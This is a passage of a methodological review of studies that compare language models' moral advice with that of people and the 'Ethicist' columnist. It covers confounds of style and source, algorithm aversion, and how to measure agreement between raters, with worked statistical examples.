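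Averaged over the ten questions, the median score was −1.40, in GPT-4's favour. A rater who never used "no preference" would reach that score by picking GPT-4 in 5.7 out of ten choices. Aharoni and colleagues report a large effect size (r = −0.64), but they compute it from a test of how consistently raters lean to one side, so it will be large if most raters favour GPT-4, even slightly.

GPT-4's lead was also uneven across the questions:

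| Question | Mean score (negative favours GPT-4) |
|---|---|
| More intelligent | −2.96 |
| More rational | −2.40 |
| Agree with more | −2.10 |
| More trustworthy | −1.54 |
| More virtuous | −1.17 |
| Fairer | −1.12 |
| Better person | −1.08 |
| More compassionate | 0.01 |

The gaps were widest on intelligence and rationality and much narrower on the questions closest to moral character. There was no difference on compassion. GPT-4's advantage was larger for moral transgressions than for breaches of convention, and the researchers suggest this may be because its justifications were more impartial and nuanced.

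The blinding worked during these ratings. When Aharoni and colleagues asked who had written the answers, only seven people suggested a machine, and more than half thought that undergraduates had written them all. The researchers then revealed that one answer in each pair came from a computer and showed the pairs again. Participants correctly identified GPT-4's answer in 58% to 82% of judgments, depending on the pair. About 70% of them mentioned word choice as a difference, and about as many mentioned length. Aharoni and colleagues think that the higher quality of GPT-4's answers may have been a clue. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the ratings to style.

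The researchers acknowledge that nobody could question the adviser, that each prompt produced a single answer from a single model, and that the human writers and raters all came from a Western population. They also suspect that the task was too easy and suggest comparing the model with people trained in ethics. The study is also limited as evidence about advice because nobody in it was asking what to do. Explaining why a stranger's robbery was wrong is easier than telling someone whether to break a friend's confidence. And since all 286 people rated the same ten pairs, recruiting more raters would not have shown how GPT-4 does on other prompts.

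### GPT-4o and GPT-4 against The Ethicist

Two other teams chose a much stronger human adviser, Kwame Anthony Appiah. He is a professor of philosophy and law at New York University and answers readers' dilemmas in the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist".

The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* describes two studies by Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025). In the first, 501 American adults rated moral explanations by GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, as slightly more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than those by other participants. In the second, 900 people rated advice from GPT-4o and from Appiah on 50 dilemmas. GPT-4o scored higher on moral correctness, trustworthiness, thoughtfulness and accuracy, but there was no significant difference in nuance. The Decoder doesn't report how large these leads were, so "outperforms"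 in its headline could describe a small difference. GPT-4o also used more moral and more positive language than Appiah, which could explain some of its advantage.

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, point out a possible problem with that comparison. At least some of the columns that Dillion and colleagues used were published in the period GPT-4o's training data covers. If the data included Appiah's reply to a letter, raters may have been comparing his advice with a reworked version of it.

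Their own pilot avoids this by using 20 Ethicist columns published after GPT-4's release in March 2023. They collected the ratings that autumn, and *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?* (Terwiesch and Meincke, 2023) first reported the results in October. To keep differences in writing style out of the comparison, they showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example. Terwiesch said in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* that GPT-4 had "learned to pretend to be Dr. Appiah". Someone who gives a chatbot a dilemma without a sample column will get advice in a different voice, which readers might like more or less.

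The researchers recruited three panels. The first consisted of experts, who were academics and clergy and received $250 each. The second consisted of MBA students at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, and the third came from Prolific, a website for paid survey work. Some people in each panel rated the usefulness of single pieces of advice from 1 to 7. The others saw both answers to a dilemma and chose the more useful one.

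| Panel | People | Usable responses, both formats | Forced choices for GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 17 | 110 | 55.5% |
| MBA students | 69 | 263 | 51.3% |
| Online participants | 100 | 517 | 59.6% |
| All | 186 | 890 | 57% |

The researchers found no significant difference between GPT-4 and Appiah in the absolute ratings. GPT-4's estimated lead was 0.11 points, but the data were compatible with anything from a quarter-point lead for Appiah to a lead of nearly half a point for GPT-4. In the forced choices, the overall 57% and the online participants' 59.6% were statistically significant, but the figures for experts and students were not.

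The results from both formats are consistent with GPT-4's advice seeming a little more useful than Appiah's, though the forced choices were better suited to detecting the difference. The reported effect sizes imply that usefulness scores had a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. If scores for the two advisers vary independently by that much, an average lead of 0.4 points is enough for GPT-4 to win 57% of direct comparisons. The absolute ratings don't rule out a lead of that size.

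The expert panel supports much less. Only 11 of the 17 experts made forced choices, and their 55.5% preference for GPT-4 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about a third to three quarters. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that the small sample probably explains the lack of significance, but they also write that the pilot demonstrates that ethics experts find the two sources equally valuable, which is too strong a claim for 17 people. The overall 57% depends heavily on the online participants, who supplied well over half of the responses. In the blind condition of a later experiment on disclosing the source, 212 new online participants chose GPT-4 only 53.7% of the time.

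Meincke and colleagues note, among other limits, that they used only one type of dilemma and a specially prompted model, and that they measured immediate preferences rather than what people go on to do. Raters also judged the advice's usefulness and writing quality together, so the scores do not separate the two.

### What beating each adviser means

The models passed the comparative Moral Turing Test in every comparison listed below, but the tests were not the same because the humans differed so much between comparisons.

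| Human side | What a win for the model supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The best of 68 students' answers, a few sentences each (Aharoni and colleagues) | Raters prefer its short explanations to good ones by beginners | Advice on what to do, or a more experienced human |
| Other survey participants (Dillion and colleagues, first study) | Its explanations seem better than those of ordinary adults writing for strangers | A friend who knows the people involved |
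| Appiah's published replies (Dillion and colleagues, second study; Meincke and colleagues) | Readers find its replies about as good as one respected columnist's, or better | Other ethicists, or Appiah in conversation |
| Replies from ten columns (Howe and colleagues) | Its advantage does not depend on one columnist | Advisers who are not writing for publication |

The Ethicist studies compare a model's advice with one columnist's, but reports of them can easily turn "as good as Appiah's column" into "as good as an expert". However distinguished Appiah is, he is only one expert. His column also differs from the advice an expert would give in person, because he can't ask the writer of the café letter what exactly she promised Daniel, or notice that she hesitates when her sister comes up. The model couldn't ask either, so the comparison removed something that a good human adviser relies on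 and that the model wasn't using anyway.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, objects to the raters instead. He told Scientific American that ethical dilemmas usually have no straightforward right answer, and that someone who reads quickly may have trouble accepting a reply that Appiah considered long and earnestly. He called it "wrongheaded" to assume that the average judgment of casual crowd workers is more reliable than Appiah's.

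Marcus's objection is strong against claims of expert-level moral advice, but it doesn't undermine the finding about perceived quality, which depends only on which letter readers preferred, however briefly they looked. It also doesn't show that Appiah's advice was better, since hasty readers can't reliably judge that either. Some raters probably did read hastily. Meincke and colleagues discarded responses given less than 20 seconds after the dilemma appeared, which removed 46 of the MBA students' 309. Most people read fewer than a hundred words in 20 seconds, so a rater could pass that filter without finishing either answer. An expert panel is the natural way to address Marcus's objection, but it would need far more than 17 people, and they would need enough time to disagree with Appiah for good reasons.

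### Newer models

OpenAI has since superseded GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so these results do not describe the advice of current models. Newer models do not necessarily get higher ratings for their advice. The expert raters in *When AI Gives Advice* put GPT-4o slightly above the newer GPT-5 on every dimension except sycophancy. To check whether GPT-4o had benefited from having the posts in its training data, three of the researchers rated answers to 20 posts from November 2025, which were too recent to be included. GPT-4o again beat the top-rated human comment.

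*Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to moral advice and uses fairly recent models. Graduate students and people with graduate degrees wrote two more options for each of 164 dilemmas that offered two courses of action. One was a compromise that kept something important from both sides, and the other reframed the problem. For the café letter, a compromise might be to give Daniel a week to tell the sister himself. A reframing might be to suggest that anyone who invests in a café should see its accounts and have a second signature on the bank account, which would protect the sister without mentioning the till.

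GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model Qwen 3.5 wrote alternatives for the same dilemmas. The instructions called for about 25 words or fewer, which limited the influence of length on the result. Pairwise comparisons and expert evaluations generally favoured the models' alternatives, which did better on structure and ethical criteria but were less practical. That weakness matters in advice because a plan can read well even when it depends on cooperation that the other person is unlikely to give.

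Choi and colleagues also recorded what people chose when shown the alternatives beside the two original options. Participants chose an alternative 60.4% of the time when humans had written the alternatives and 62.2% when GPT-5 had. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different dilemmas and the researchers had filtered GPT-5's alternatives. Still, it suggests that people can clearly prefer one text to another while hardly changing what they choose to do. Fifteen language models given the same task chose the human alternatives 41.0% of the time and GPT-5's 82.0%, which is a good reason not to replace human raters with models to save money.

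## Separating the substance of advice from its style and source

Raters who prefer a model's answer to a columnist's may like the substance of the advice, meaning its verdict, reasons and practical steps. They may also be responding to its prose or to who they think wrote it. Style and source are confounds because they vary along with the substance and could produce a difference in ratings by themselves.

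One sentence in the dry answer to the café letter reads, "She needs to know that to decide for herself." A model might instead write, "Respecting your sister's autonomy means making sure that her decision is fully informed." The reason is the same, but the second sentence is longer, smoother and more openly moral, so a rater could easily conclude that its writer had thought harder.

### The dispute over GPT-4's style

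This worry applies to the study by Aharoni and colleagues, whose raters thought more highly of GPT-4's short moral explanations than of philosophy students'. In November 2025 the journal that had published the study ran a reply by Warren and four co-authors, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*. Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026) write in *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* that the reply suggests specialised language and advanced psycholinguistic features (measurable properties of wording that affect how people process a text) can predispose readers to see a machine as morally superior.

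That is plausible, but the original ten pairs of texts cannot show that style was the cause. GPT-4 wrote one text in every pair and a student wrote the other, so texts that differed in vocabulary also differed in author, and possibly in reasoning. To isolate the effect of style, researchers would have to change a text's style while keeping its reasons the same.

Aharoni and Nahmias published a response in the same journal. The two sides may not disagree much, because Liew and colleagues cite both for the view that such ratings depend more on linguistic cues than on the quality of the reasoning, although a shared citation is weak evidence of agreement.

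Liew and colleagues also ran a survey that suggests how polish might affect moral ratings. They asked 758 people to imagine seeking a chatbot's advice on moral dilemmas. People who found the chatbot more likeable or intelligent also tended to find it more moral, but neither quality was associated with seeing it as more autonomous. The same people gave all the ratings in one survey, so a generally good opinion of chatbots could have raised every score.

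Some evidence points the other way. *A moral Turing test* collected yes/no verdicts and short justifications on 60 scenarios from 30 people and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, then showed them to 230 raters. The raters treated length, typing errors and the use of "I" as clues to who had written a text, but none of these features predicted whether they agreed with the original texts. These features are crude, however, and a rater could ignore typing errors and still be impressed by a word like "autonomy".

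Flattery can also raise ratings, and controls for style will mostly fail to remove it because it depends more on what an answer tells its reader than on how the answer is phrased.

### Four ways to control for style

Matching length is the easiest control, and it removes any advantage an answer gets from being longer. Howe and colleagues found that ChatGPT kept its lead over columnists at equal length. Meincke and colleagues went a little further by also having GPT-4 imitate the columnist's voice. Answers of equal length can still differ in vocabulary, tone and structure, and a tight word limit may exclude some of the reasons behind the advice.

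A more thorough approach is for an editor to list the verdict, reasons and practical steps in each answer, then write up both lists in the same plain prose. This removes most differences in polish and moral vocabulary, including some that nobody thought to measure. But the editor may also change the substance. "You would be betraying Daniel" and "you would be passing on what Daniel said" differ in tone, but "betraying" also carries a moral judgment, so removing the word removes part of the argument.

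*A moral Turing test* includes a rewriting experiment that shows how this can go wrong. The researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite justifications written by its older version, davinci-002, to sound more human. The prompt asked for the same meaning in simple language, with no abstract concepts, occasional spelling mistakes and fewer than 120 characters, or about twenty words. The dry answer to the café letter has 63 words, so at that length it could have kept perhaps one of its reasons.

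In scenarios where the respondent would personally harm someone, as in the footbridge dilemma, raters agreed with the models' original answers more than with people's. They showed no clear preference when the models' answers were rewritten, which the researchers take as a sign that linguistic quality probably affects how acceptable a moral judgment seems. But the rewriting may also have removed good reasons from the answers. In addition, the rewritten answers came from davinci-002, which had no significant lead in these scenarios before the rewriting. The newer version, davinci-003, had the clear lead, but the researchers did not rewrite its answers.

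Researchers who already have ratings can add style measures to a regression, a statistical model that estimates how much each of several factors contributes to a score:

rating = a + b × (1 if a model wrote the answer, 0 if a person did) + c × length + d × grammatical complexity + e × share of moral words

Here b estimates how far the model's answers still lead human answers that match them on the other three measures. Carrasco-Farré (2024), in *Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how?*, compared persuasive arguments by models and people on measures of this kind, including lexical and grammatical complexity, sentiment and moral language. The method takes little extra work because it uses existing texts, but it needs many of them, with enough overlap in style between those by people and those by models. With only ten pairs, the estimate of b would be almost worthless, because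 nearly all the longer and more formal texts might come from the model.

A regression that controls for style can also remove some of the substance. An answer that weighs a promise, a sister's right to know and a debt already repaid will probably contain more moral words than one that considers only the promise. Controlling for the number of moral words would then take away credit for the extra considerations.

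Researchers can avoid some of these problems by presenting each set of reasons in every style. This takes more work than the other controls, but it lets them estimate how much of a gap in ratings comes from the reasons and how much from the style.

### A worked two-by-two

Suppose a columnist and a model both answer the café letter, and raters score the moral quality of each answer from 1 to 7. The columnist's original averages 4.6 and the model's 5.6, so the model leads by a full point. An editor then writes the columnist's reasons in the model's voice and the model's reasons in the columnist's voice. Each of the four versions goes to 100 different raters, with these invented results:

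| | Columnist's voice | Model's voice |
|---|---|---|
| Columnist's content | 4.6 | 5.2 |
| Model's content | 4.8 | 5.6 |

In the columnist's voice, switching to the model's content adds 0.2. In the model's voice, the same switch adds 0.4. The content part of the gap is the average of the two, and the style part works the same way along the rows:

content part = ½ × [(4.8 − 4.6) + (5.6 − 5.2)] = 0.3

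style part = ½ × [(5.2 − 4.6) + (5.6 − 4.8)] = 0.7

The parts add up to the original gap of 1.0, and style accounts for 70% of it. Averaging matters because the share credited to content depends on the order of the switches. It is 0.2 if the content is changed first and 0.4 if the style is changed first.

If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1.6 points, about what the usefulness scores in the Ethicist pilot imply, each part has a margin of error of roughly 0.31. That puts the style part between 0.39 and 1.01 and the content part between −0.01 and 0.61. Because the content range includes zero, the team could say that the model's prose helped it but not that its reasons did. Four times as many raters would halve the margin, but the result would still apply only to this letter.

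The original ratings alone could not have shown any of this. Suppose the columnist's original answer still scored 4.6 and the model's 5.6, but the columnist's content scored 5.9 in the model's voice and the model's content scored 4.3 in the columnist's. The content part would then be −0.3 and the style part 1.3. The model would still win the ordinary comparison by one point, even though raters preferred the columnist's content.

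In this design an editor rewrites only the two mixed versions, which may make them clumsier than the others. It is better to write all four from bare lists of reasons, so that any clumsiness affects every version, and to have other people list the reasons in each finished text to check that none is missing. The team should also decide beforehand what counts as style. The plan to ring Daniel tonight is content. Sympathy for the person seeking advice is harder to classify, because kindness to someone in distress may be part of advising them well, so a team that counts all warmth as style is making a moral judgment.

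The effect of style may also depend on the dilemma. PsyPost's *new research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes an experiment that compared a warm chatbot with one that sounded competent. When the stakes were low, participants generally found the warm one more trustworthy. In severe cases, they credited the competent one with more moral agency and emotional capacity, particularly when it recommended a harsh trade-off. Researchers therefore can't measure the effect of warmth in low-stakes dilemmas and use it to correct ratings of advice on severe ones, such as assisted suicide.

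### Telling raters who wrote the advice

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount advice because it comes from an algorithm. In earlier research that Meincke and colleagues review, people generally trusted algorithms with objective, data-driven decisions but were more hesitant to trust them with subjective decisions, especially moral ones. Most of that research predates the wide use of language models, and its participants often saw either no actual advice or only a recommendation without reasons.

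To test the aversion with real advice, Meincke and colleagues ran a registered experiment, for which the journal had accepted the plan in advance. They used the 20 dilemmas from their pilot, with answers by GPT-4 and Appiah. The 642 online participants each considered five of the dilemmas in one of three conditions:

| People | What they saw | Question | Choices for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 219 | The dilemma alone | Would you prefer advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT? | 27.4% |
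| 211 | The dilemma and both answers, with sources named | Which advice is more useful to the reader? | 46.8% |
| 212 | The dilemma and both answers, with sources hidden | Which advice is more useful to the reader? | 53.7% |

The rise from 27.4% to 46.8% is the more striking result but is harder to interpret. Meincke and colleagues attribute it to people seeing how good the AI's advice was, but the question also changed. Participants who saw only the dilemma chose an adviser, while those who also read the answers compared two texts. Someone could find GPT-4's text more useful and still want a person to answer their own letter, as many of Howe and colleagues' participants evidently did. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that the change of question may partly explain the rise, and that their wording differed slightly from what they had registered. Asking both questions of everyone who read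 the answers would have separated the two explanations.

On four dilemmas, participants who read the answers chose GPT-4's advice less often than participants who chose without reading them. These dilemmas tended to be less emotional, such as whether to move unattended beach gear, and Appiah had given clear directions while GPT-4 was more abstract.

Comparing participants who saw the sources with those who did not is much cleaner, because both groups read identical texts and answered the same question. Hiding the sources raised the AI's share of choices by 6.9 percentage points and the odds of choosing it by 38% (95% confidence interval 10% to 73%). A programming error dropped the attention checks that Meincke and colleagues had planned after each dilemma. Their absence may have added noise and made the difference look smaller than it was.

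Participants also rated the usefulness of each answer from 1 to 7. Average ratings worked out from the published estimates show where the gap came from:

| | Sources hidden | Sources named | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appiah | 4.94 | 5.18 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4 | 5.05 | 4.90 | −0.15 |

Naming the sources seems to have helped Appiah more than it hurt GPT-4, whose drop was small enough to be due to chance. *A moral Turing test* cites a similar result for persuasive content such as advertisements, where revealing the source narrowed the gap between human and AI work without lowering ratings of the AI's. Some of this effect may therefore be extra credit for humans rather than aversion to machines. Appiah is an expert, so part of the credit could be for his credentials. Telling some raters that an ordinary reader wrote his text would help to settle that.

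Meincke and colleagues use "aversion" even more loosely in their abstract, where they count the 46.3% of choices for Appiah with the sources hidden as remaining algorithm aversion. But people who didn't know which answer came from the algorithm can't have rejected it for that reason. They may have liked Appiah's answer better.

### When raters guess the source

Raters still form a view about who wrote an answer when the names are hidden. In *A moral Turing test*, raters knew that some of the texts came from an AI and earned a small bonus for each correct guess. They were right 64% of the time when the human texts were mixed with davinci-002's, and 71% of the time when they were mixed with davinci-003's.

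The researchers then compared agreement by who had actually written each text and by who raters thought had written it. Raters agreed more with human-written texts on everyday choices, such as when to buy a computer, and more with model-written texts on dilemmas involving personal harm. But they agreed more with texts they thought were human-written in all three kinds of scenario, by 0.67 standard deviations for everyday choices, 0.31 for moral dilemmas with only indirect harm, and 0.50 for those with personal harm. So on dilemmas involving personal harm, raters tended to agree with the models' answers while believing that people had written them.

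The researchers suggest that raters favour answers they believe came from their own group. The data are equally consistent with raters disliking an answer and then concluding that a machine wrote it. The study did not assign raters' beliefs about the source, so it cannot establish whether those beliefs influenced the ratings or the reverse. It was also not preregistered, and the pattern was missing for davinci-003 on personal dilemmas. Meincke and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that knowing the source changes a judgment, because it randomized who saw the names.

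A team could combine the strengths of both by attaching labels at random. Half the raters would see the café answer labelled "written by a person" and half "written by an AI", regardless of who wrote it. Any difference between the two groups would have to come from the label. Some of the labels would be false, so the team would need ethical approval for the deception and would have to tell participants the truth afterwards.

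### What people expect a machine to recommend

Raters also have expectations about how machines reason. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, studied trust in human and AI advisers who did or did not give utilitarian advice, which puts the best overall outcome first. Digital Journal reports that people trusted both human and AI advisers more when they kept to moral rules, especially when the alternative involved direct harm. People also expected AI to be the more utilitarian adviser, as the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* explains, and trusted it less when it gave utilitarian advice.

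This could explain some of the distrust of AI advisers, but apparently not all. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett cite Myers and Everett's finding that people rate human advisers as more trustworthy even when the advice is identical. Digital Journal reports that participants who agreed with an AI's decision still expected to disagree with it in future. The field study *Robots in the moral loop* found similar distrust of advice on ethical decisions in a military setting. One participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer", and others gave the machine no credit even when its advice matched their own thinking.

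Because of these expectations, raters may use the content of advice to guess its hidden source, sometimes wrongly. In *A moral Turing test*, raters were more likely to disagree with justifications that used words associated with costs and benefits, such as "lives" and "save". In the rewritten texts, where length and typing errors revealed little about the source, raters also took such words as a sign of AI. Yet the models had been no more utilitarian than the people, and davinci-003 was less so on personal dilemmas. A columnist who told the café writer that her sister's possible loss outweighs Daniel's embarrassment might therefore be rated lower both for the argument and for sounding like a chatbot.

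To separate these effects, a team could write two replies to the café letter that both recommend telling the sister. One would argue that telling her does less harm than staying silent, and the other that she has a right to know what she is risking. The team would again randomly label each reply as human or AI. If the AI label lowered ratings of both replies equally, the cause would be general distrust of machines. If it lowered ratings of only the reply about harm, raters would be reacting to a machine that reasons as they feared it would. The team should ask separately how good the advice is and how far the rater would trust the adviser with another problem, since Myers and Everett's participants could accept a machine's decision and still doubt the next one.

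## Measuring how far raters agree

An answer to the café letter could average 5.6 out of 7 because nearly everyone gave it a 5 or a 6, or because 77 people in 100 gave it a 7 and the other 23 gave it a 1. In the second case, a sizeable minority thinks the advice is terrible, which the average doesn't show. Measures of inter-rater reliability can distinguish the two cases, but different measures can give very different figures for the same ratings.

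### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two raters each mark the same 50 answers as sound or unsound advice:

| | Rater B: sound | Rater B: unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: sound | 30 | 6 |
| Rater A: unsound | 4 | 10 |

They agree on 40 of the 50, or 80%. But both call most answers sound, so they would often agree even if each marked answers at random at their usual rate. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

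κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Rater A calls 72% of the answers sound and Rater B 68%, so chance agreement is 0.72 × 0.68 + 0.28 × 0.32 = 0.58. Their observed agreement is 0.80, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Fleiss' kappa applies a similar correction to three or more raters.

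Kappa can be low even when raters almost always agree, if nearly all the items belong in one category. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), two raters checked 100 altered moral dilemmas. One question was whether the alteration had changed the intended feature. One rater said yes every time and the other said yes 98 times, so they agreed on 98% of the dilemmas. The agreement expected by chance was also 98%, so kappa is 0.

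Kappa is still useful despite this. The same raters also looked for unintended changes, and they agreed on 75% of the dilemmas with a kappa of −0.04. One rater reported such changes in 19 dilemmas and the other in 8. Given those totals, 75% agreement means that they both flagged only one of the same dilemmas. Most of their agreement came from both saying no, and they had almost no shared idea of what counted as an unintended change.

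*The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (2022), whose annotators looked for fairly rare kinds of moral language, reports an adjusted kappa alongside the ordinary one. With two raters and two categories, the adjusted kappa is twice the observed agreement minus 1. It is 0.96 for the first question about the altered dilemmas, which seems fair, and 0.50 for the second, which is much too high. Publishing the table of counts avoids the problem, because readers can then see which categories the raters agreed on.

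### Agreement on a scale

Ordinary kappa treats a 6 and a 7 as no closer than a 1 and a 7. Krippendorff's alpha can take account of the distance between scores, and it also works with any number of raters and with missing ratings:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Take three raters who score the moral quality of four answers from 1 to 7:

| | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Mean |
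|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Answer 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Answer 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Answer 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 3 |

On answer 1, the three pairs of raters differ by 1, 1 and 2 points, so the average squared difference is (1 + 1 + 4) / 3 = 2. The averages for the other answers are 8, 2 and 8, so the observed disagreement is (2 + 8 + 2 + 8) / 4 = 5. The disagreement expected by chance is the average squared difference across all 66 possible pairs of the twelve scores, regardless of which answer each score belongs to, and it equals 6.36. Alpha is 1 − 5/6.36 = 0.21, which is low.

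The raters rank the answers almost identically, and all three put answer 1 first and answer 4 last. Their scores differ because Rater B is harsh and Rater C is generous. The intraclass correlation (ICC) can separate harshness from other disagreement. It is the share of the variance in scores that comes from the answers themselves.

The four answer means have a variance of 1.67, and the three raters' own averages (4.5, 3 and 6) have a variance of 2.25. After subtracting the effects of answer and rater from each score, the leftover variance is 0.33. A little of this leftover variation also gets into the means, so the true variance between answers is about 1.67 − 0.33/3 = 1.56, and between raters about 2.25 − 0.33/4 = 2.17. That gives two versions of the ICC:

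absolute agreement = 1.56 / (1.56 + 2.17 + 0.33) = 0.38

consistency = 1.56 / (1.56 + 0.33) = 0.82

The same twelve scores therefore give reliabilities of 0.21, 0.38 and 0.82. If every rater scores both the model's answer and the columnist's, a harsh rater lowers both scores and the comparison between them still holds, so consistency is the right measure. If different people rate each answer, a few harsh raters in one group can make its answer look worse, so the team needs absolute agreement. A paper that reports a reliability of 0.82 should state which kind of reliability that is.

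### When the questions agree but the raters don't

Aharoni and colleagues report a reliability of .824 for their ten questions about GPT-4's and the students' explanations. This is easy to mistake for agreement between raters. The figure is Cronbach's alpha, which measures whether the questions move together. For k questions, it is

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances of the questions / variance of the raters' totals)

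Cronbach's alpha is high when the raters who favoured GPT-4 most on one question also favoured it most on the others. With ten questions, an alpha of 0.824 corresponds to an average correlation between questions of about 0.32.

Cronbach's alpha has little to do with agreement between raters, as an extreme case shows. Suppose half the raters choose GPT-4 on all ten questions for all ten pairs, and the other half always choose the student. Each rater scores −10 or +10 on each question, so each question has a variance of 100. The totals are −100 or +100, with a variance of 10,000. Alpha is then 10/9 × (1 − 1,000/10,000) = 1, its maximum, even though the two halves disagree on every question. If all the raters had agreed perfectly, their totals would have had zero variance, and alpha would have been undefined because the formula divides by that variance.

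A general good impression can also produce a high alpha. A rater who enjoys smooth prose may tick the same answer for intelligence, fairness and virtue without judging each one separately. Aharoni and colleagues had planned to average the answers into one quality score if alpha passed .80. This is a normal use of alpha, but a high alpha doesn't show that the average measures moral quality.

The researchers did check agreement in another part of the study, where two trained raters coded participants' comments on why an answer seemed computer-generated. The raters looked for themes such as formality and thoroughness. Only one theme, rational versus emotional, reached moderate reliability (weighted kappa 0.65), so the researchers analysed only that one.

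### Stable averages

Low agreement between individual raters need not make their average unreliable. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over k raters when the reliability of a single rater is r:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If r is 0.20, the average of 10 raters has a reliability of 2/2.8 = 0.71, and the average of 30 raters has 6/6.8 = 0.88. A team that wants a reliability of 0.80 needs 16 raters per answer.

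*The Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID)*, a collection of 2,941 photographs, shows the same effect in real moral ratings. People rated how moral or immoral the content of each photograph was and how much it made them think of concepts such as fairness or loyalty. For single ratings, the ICC was only "fair" for morality (between .40 and .60) and "poor" for the concepts (below .40). Averaging the roughly 35 ratings each photograph received on each question raised the ICC to "excellent" (.75 or above) for morality and all the concepts.

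A reliability of 0.88 means that a second set of 30 raters would give the answers much the same averages as the first, but individual raters can still disagree widely. With a single-rater reliability of 0.20, 80% of the variance in individual scores comes from something other than the answer. Suppose half of all readers give the dry café answer a 2 and the other half give it a 6. The average is 4, a score that nobody gave. Using 300 raters instead of 30 would only make the estimate of that average more precise, reducing its standard error from about 0.37 to 0.12.

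### Dilemmas are a sample too

Adding raters makes an average more precise for the dilemmas in the study. Readers usually want to know about other dilemmas too, and a model's advantage may vary between dilemmas. If the standard deviation of that advantage is 0.5 points, a study with ten dilemmas has a standard error of at least 0.5/√10 = 0.16 points, however many people rate them. With fifty dilemmas, the minimum is 0.07.

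In practice, the raters add some error of their own. If different people rate each dilemma and each compares both answers, then

standard error = √(dilemma variance / dilemmas + rater variance / total comparisons)

Suppose raters of the same dilemma differ in how far they prefer the model's answer, with a standard deviation of 2 points:

| Dilemmas | Raters per dilemma | Total comparisons | Standard error |
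|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 300 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 300 | 3,000 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 6 | 300 | 0.14 |
| 50 | 30 | 1,500 | 0.09 |

Spreading 300 comparisons over fifty dilemmas gives a more precise result than spreading 3,000 over ten. With ten dilemmas, even unlimited raters would leave a 95% margin of error of about 0.36 points, so a lead of 0.3 points could easily disappear with ten different dilemmas.

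Researchers usually handle both kinds of sampling with a mixed model. This is a regression that estimates an overall effect and also allows for differences between raters and between dilemmas:

score = average human score + model's average lead + rater's leniency + dilemma's general appeal + extra lead on this dilemma + noise

The first two terms apply only when a model wrote the answer. The rater and dilemma terms are called random effects because the regression treats these raters and dilemmas as samples from larger populations.

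Meincke and colleagues used mixed models for their Ethicist studies, and their published estimates show how much choices can vary between dilemmas. When they compared choices made with the sources hidden and with the sources named, the standard deviation between dilemmas was 0.617 in log-odds, the scale used for choices in these models. Hiding the sources shifted choices by only 0.323 on the same scale. A typical participant who didn't know the sources would have about a 39% chance of choosing GPT-4 on a dilemma one standard deviation below average, and about a 69% chance on a dilemma one standard deviation above.

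Meincke and colleagues left out a term that would let GPT-4's lead vary by dilemma. This matters little for the forced choices, where the dilemma effect already captures how far each dilemma favours GPT-4. In the pilot's absolute ratings, the dilemma effect shows only whether both advisers scored well on that dilemma. If GPT-4's lead varied between dilemmas, their interval for its average lead is probably too narrow.

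### "No significant difference"

That interval, from −0.26 to 0.48 points, includes zero, and Meincke and colleagues describe the two advisers as on par. But a non-significant result can mean either that the advisers are nearly equal or that the study was too small to detect a difference. A study with three raters and two letters, for example, would almost certainly find no significant difference between Appiah and a much worse adviser.

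A claim of equivalence needs its own test. The researchers choose a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter, and check whether the 90% confidence interval for the true difference falls entirely within that margin in both directions. In the pilot, the interval runs from about −0.21 to 0.43, so GPT-4 and Appiah would count as equivalent with a margin of 0.5 points but not with a margin of 0.3. Because the result depends on the margin, the researchers should choose and publish it before seeing any data.

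The comparative Moral Turing Test requires less than equivalence because a model that beats the human also passes, so only the lower end of the interval matters. Based on the pilot's ratings, GPT-4 is unlikely to have trailed Appiah in perceived usefulness by more than about 0.2 points. This is reasonable evidence of a pass if readers accept a shortfall of that size.

### What published ratings show

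Raters tend to agree less when a question calls for a moral judgment, even if they agree well about other features of a case. In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) had three annotators label 100 everyday dilemmas. Fleiss' kappa was 0.92 for which option would be better for the person described. It was 0.71 for whether that person played a good, bad or neutral role, a question that calls for more moral judgment.

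Lo, Araque and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *That is Unacceptable*. Their 57 annotators read YouTube comments about celebrities in public disgrace. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.501 for whether a comment attacked or defended the celebrity, and 0.222 for how acceptable the comment was. Careless raters would presumably have shown low agreement on both questions, so people seem able to read a text the same way and still judge it differently.

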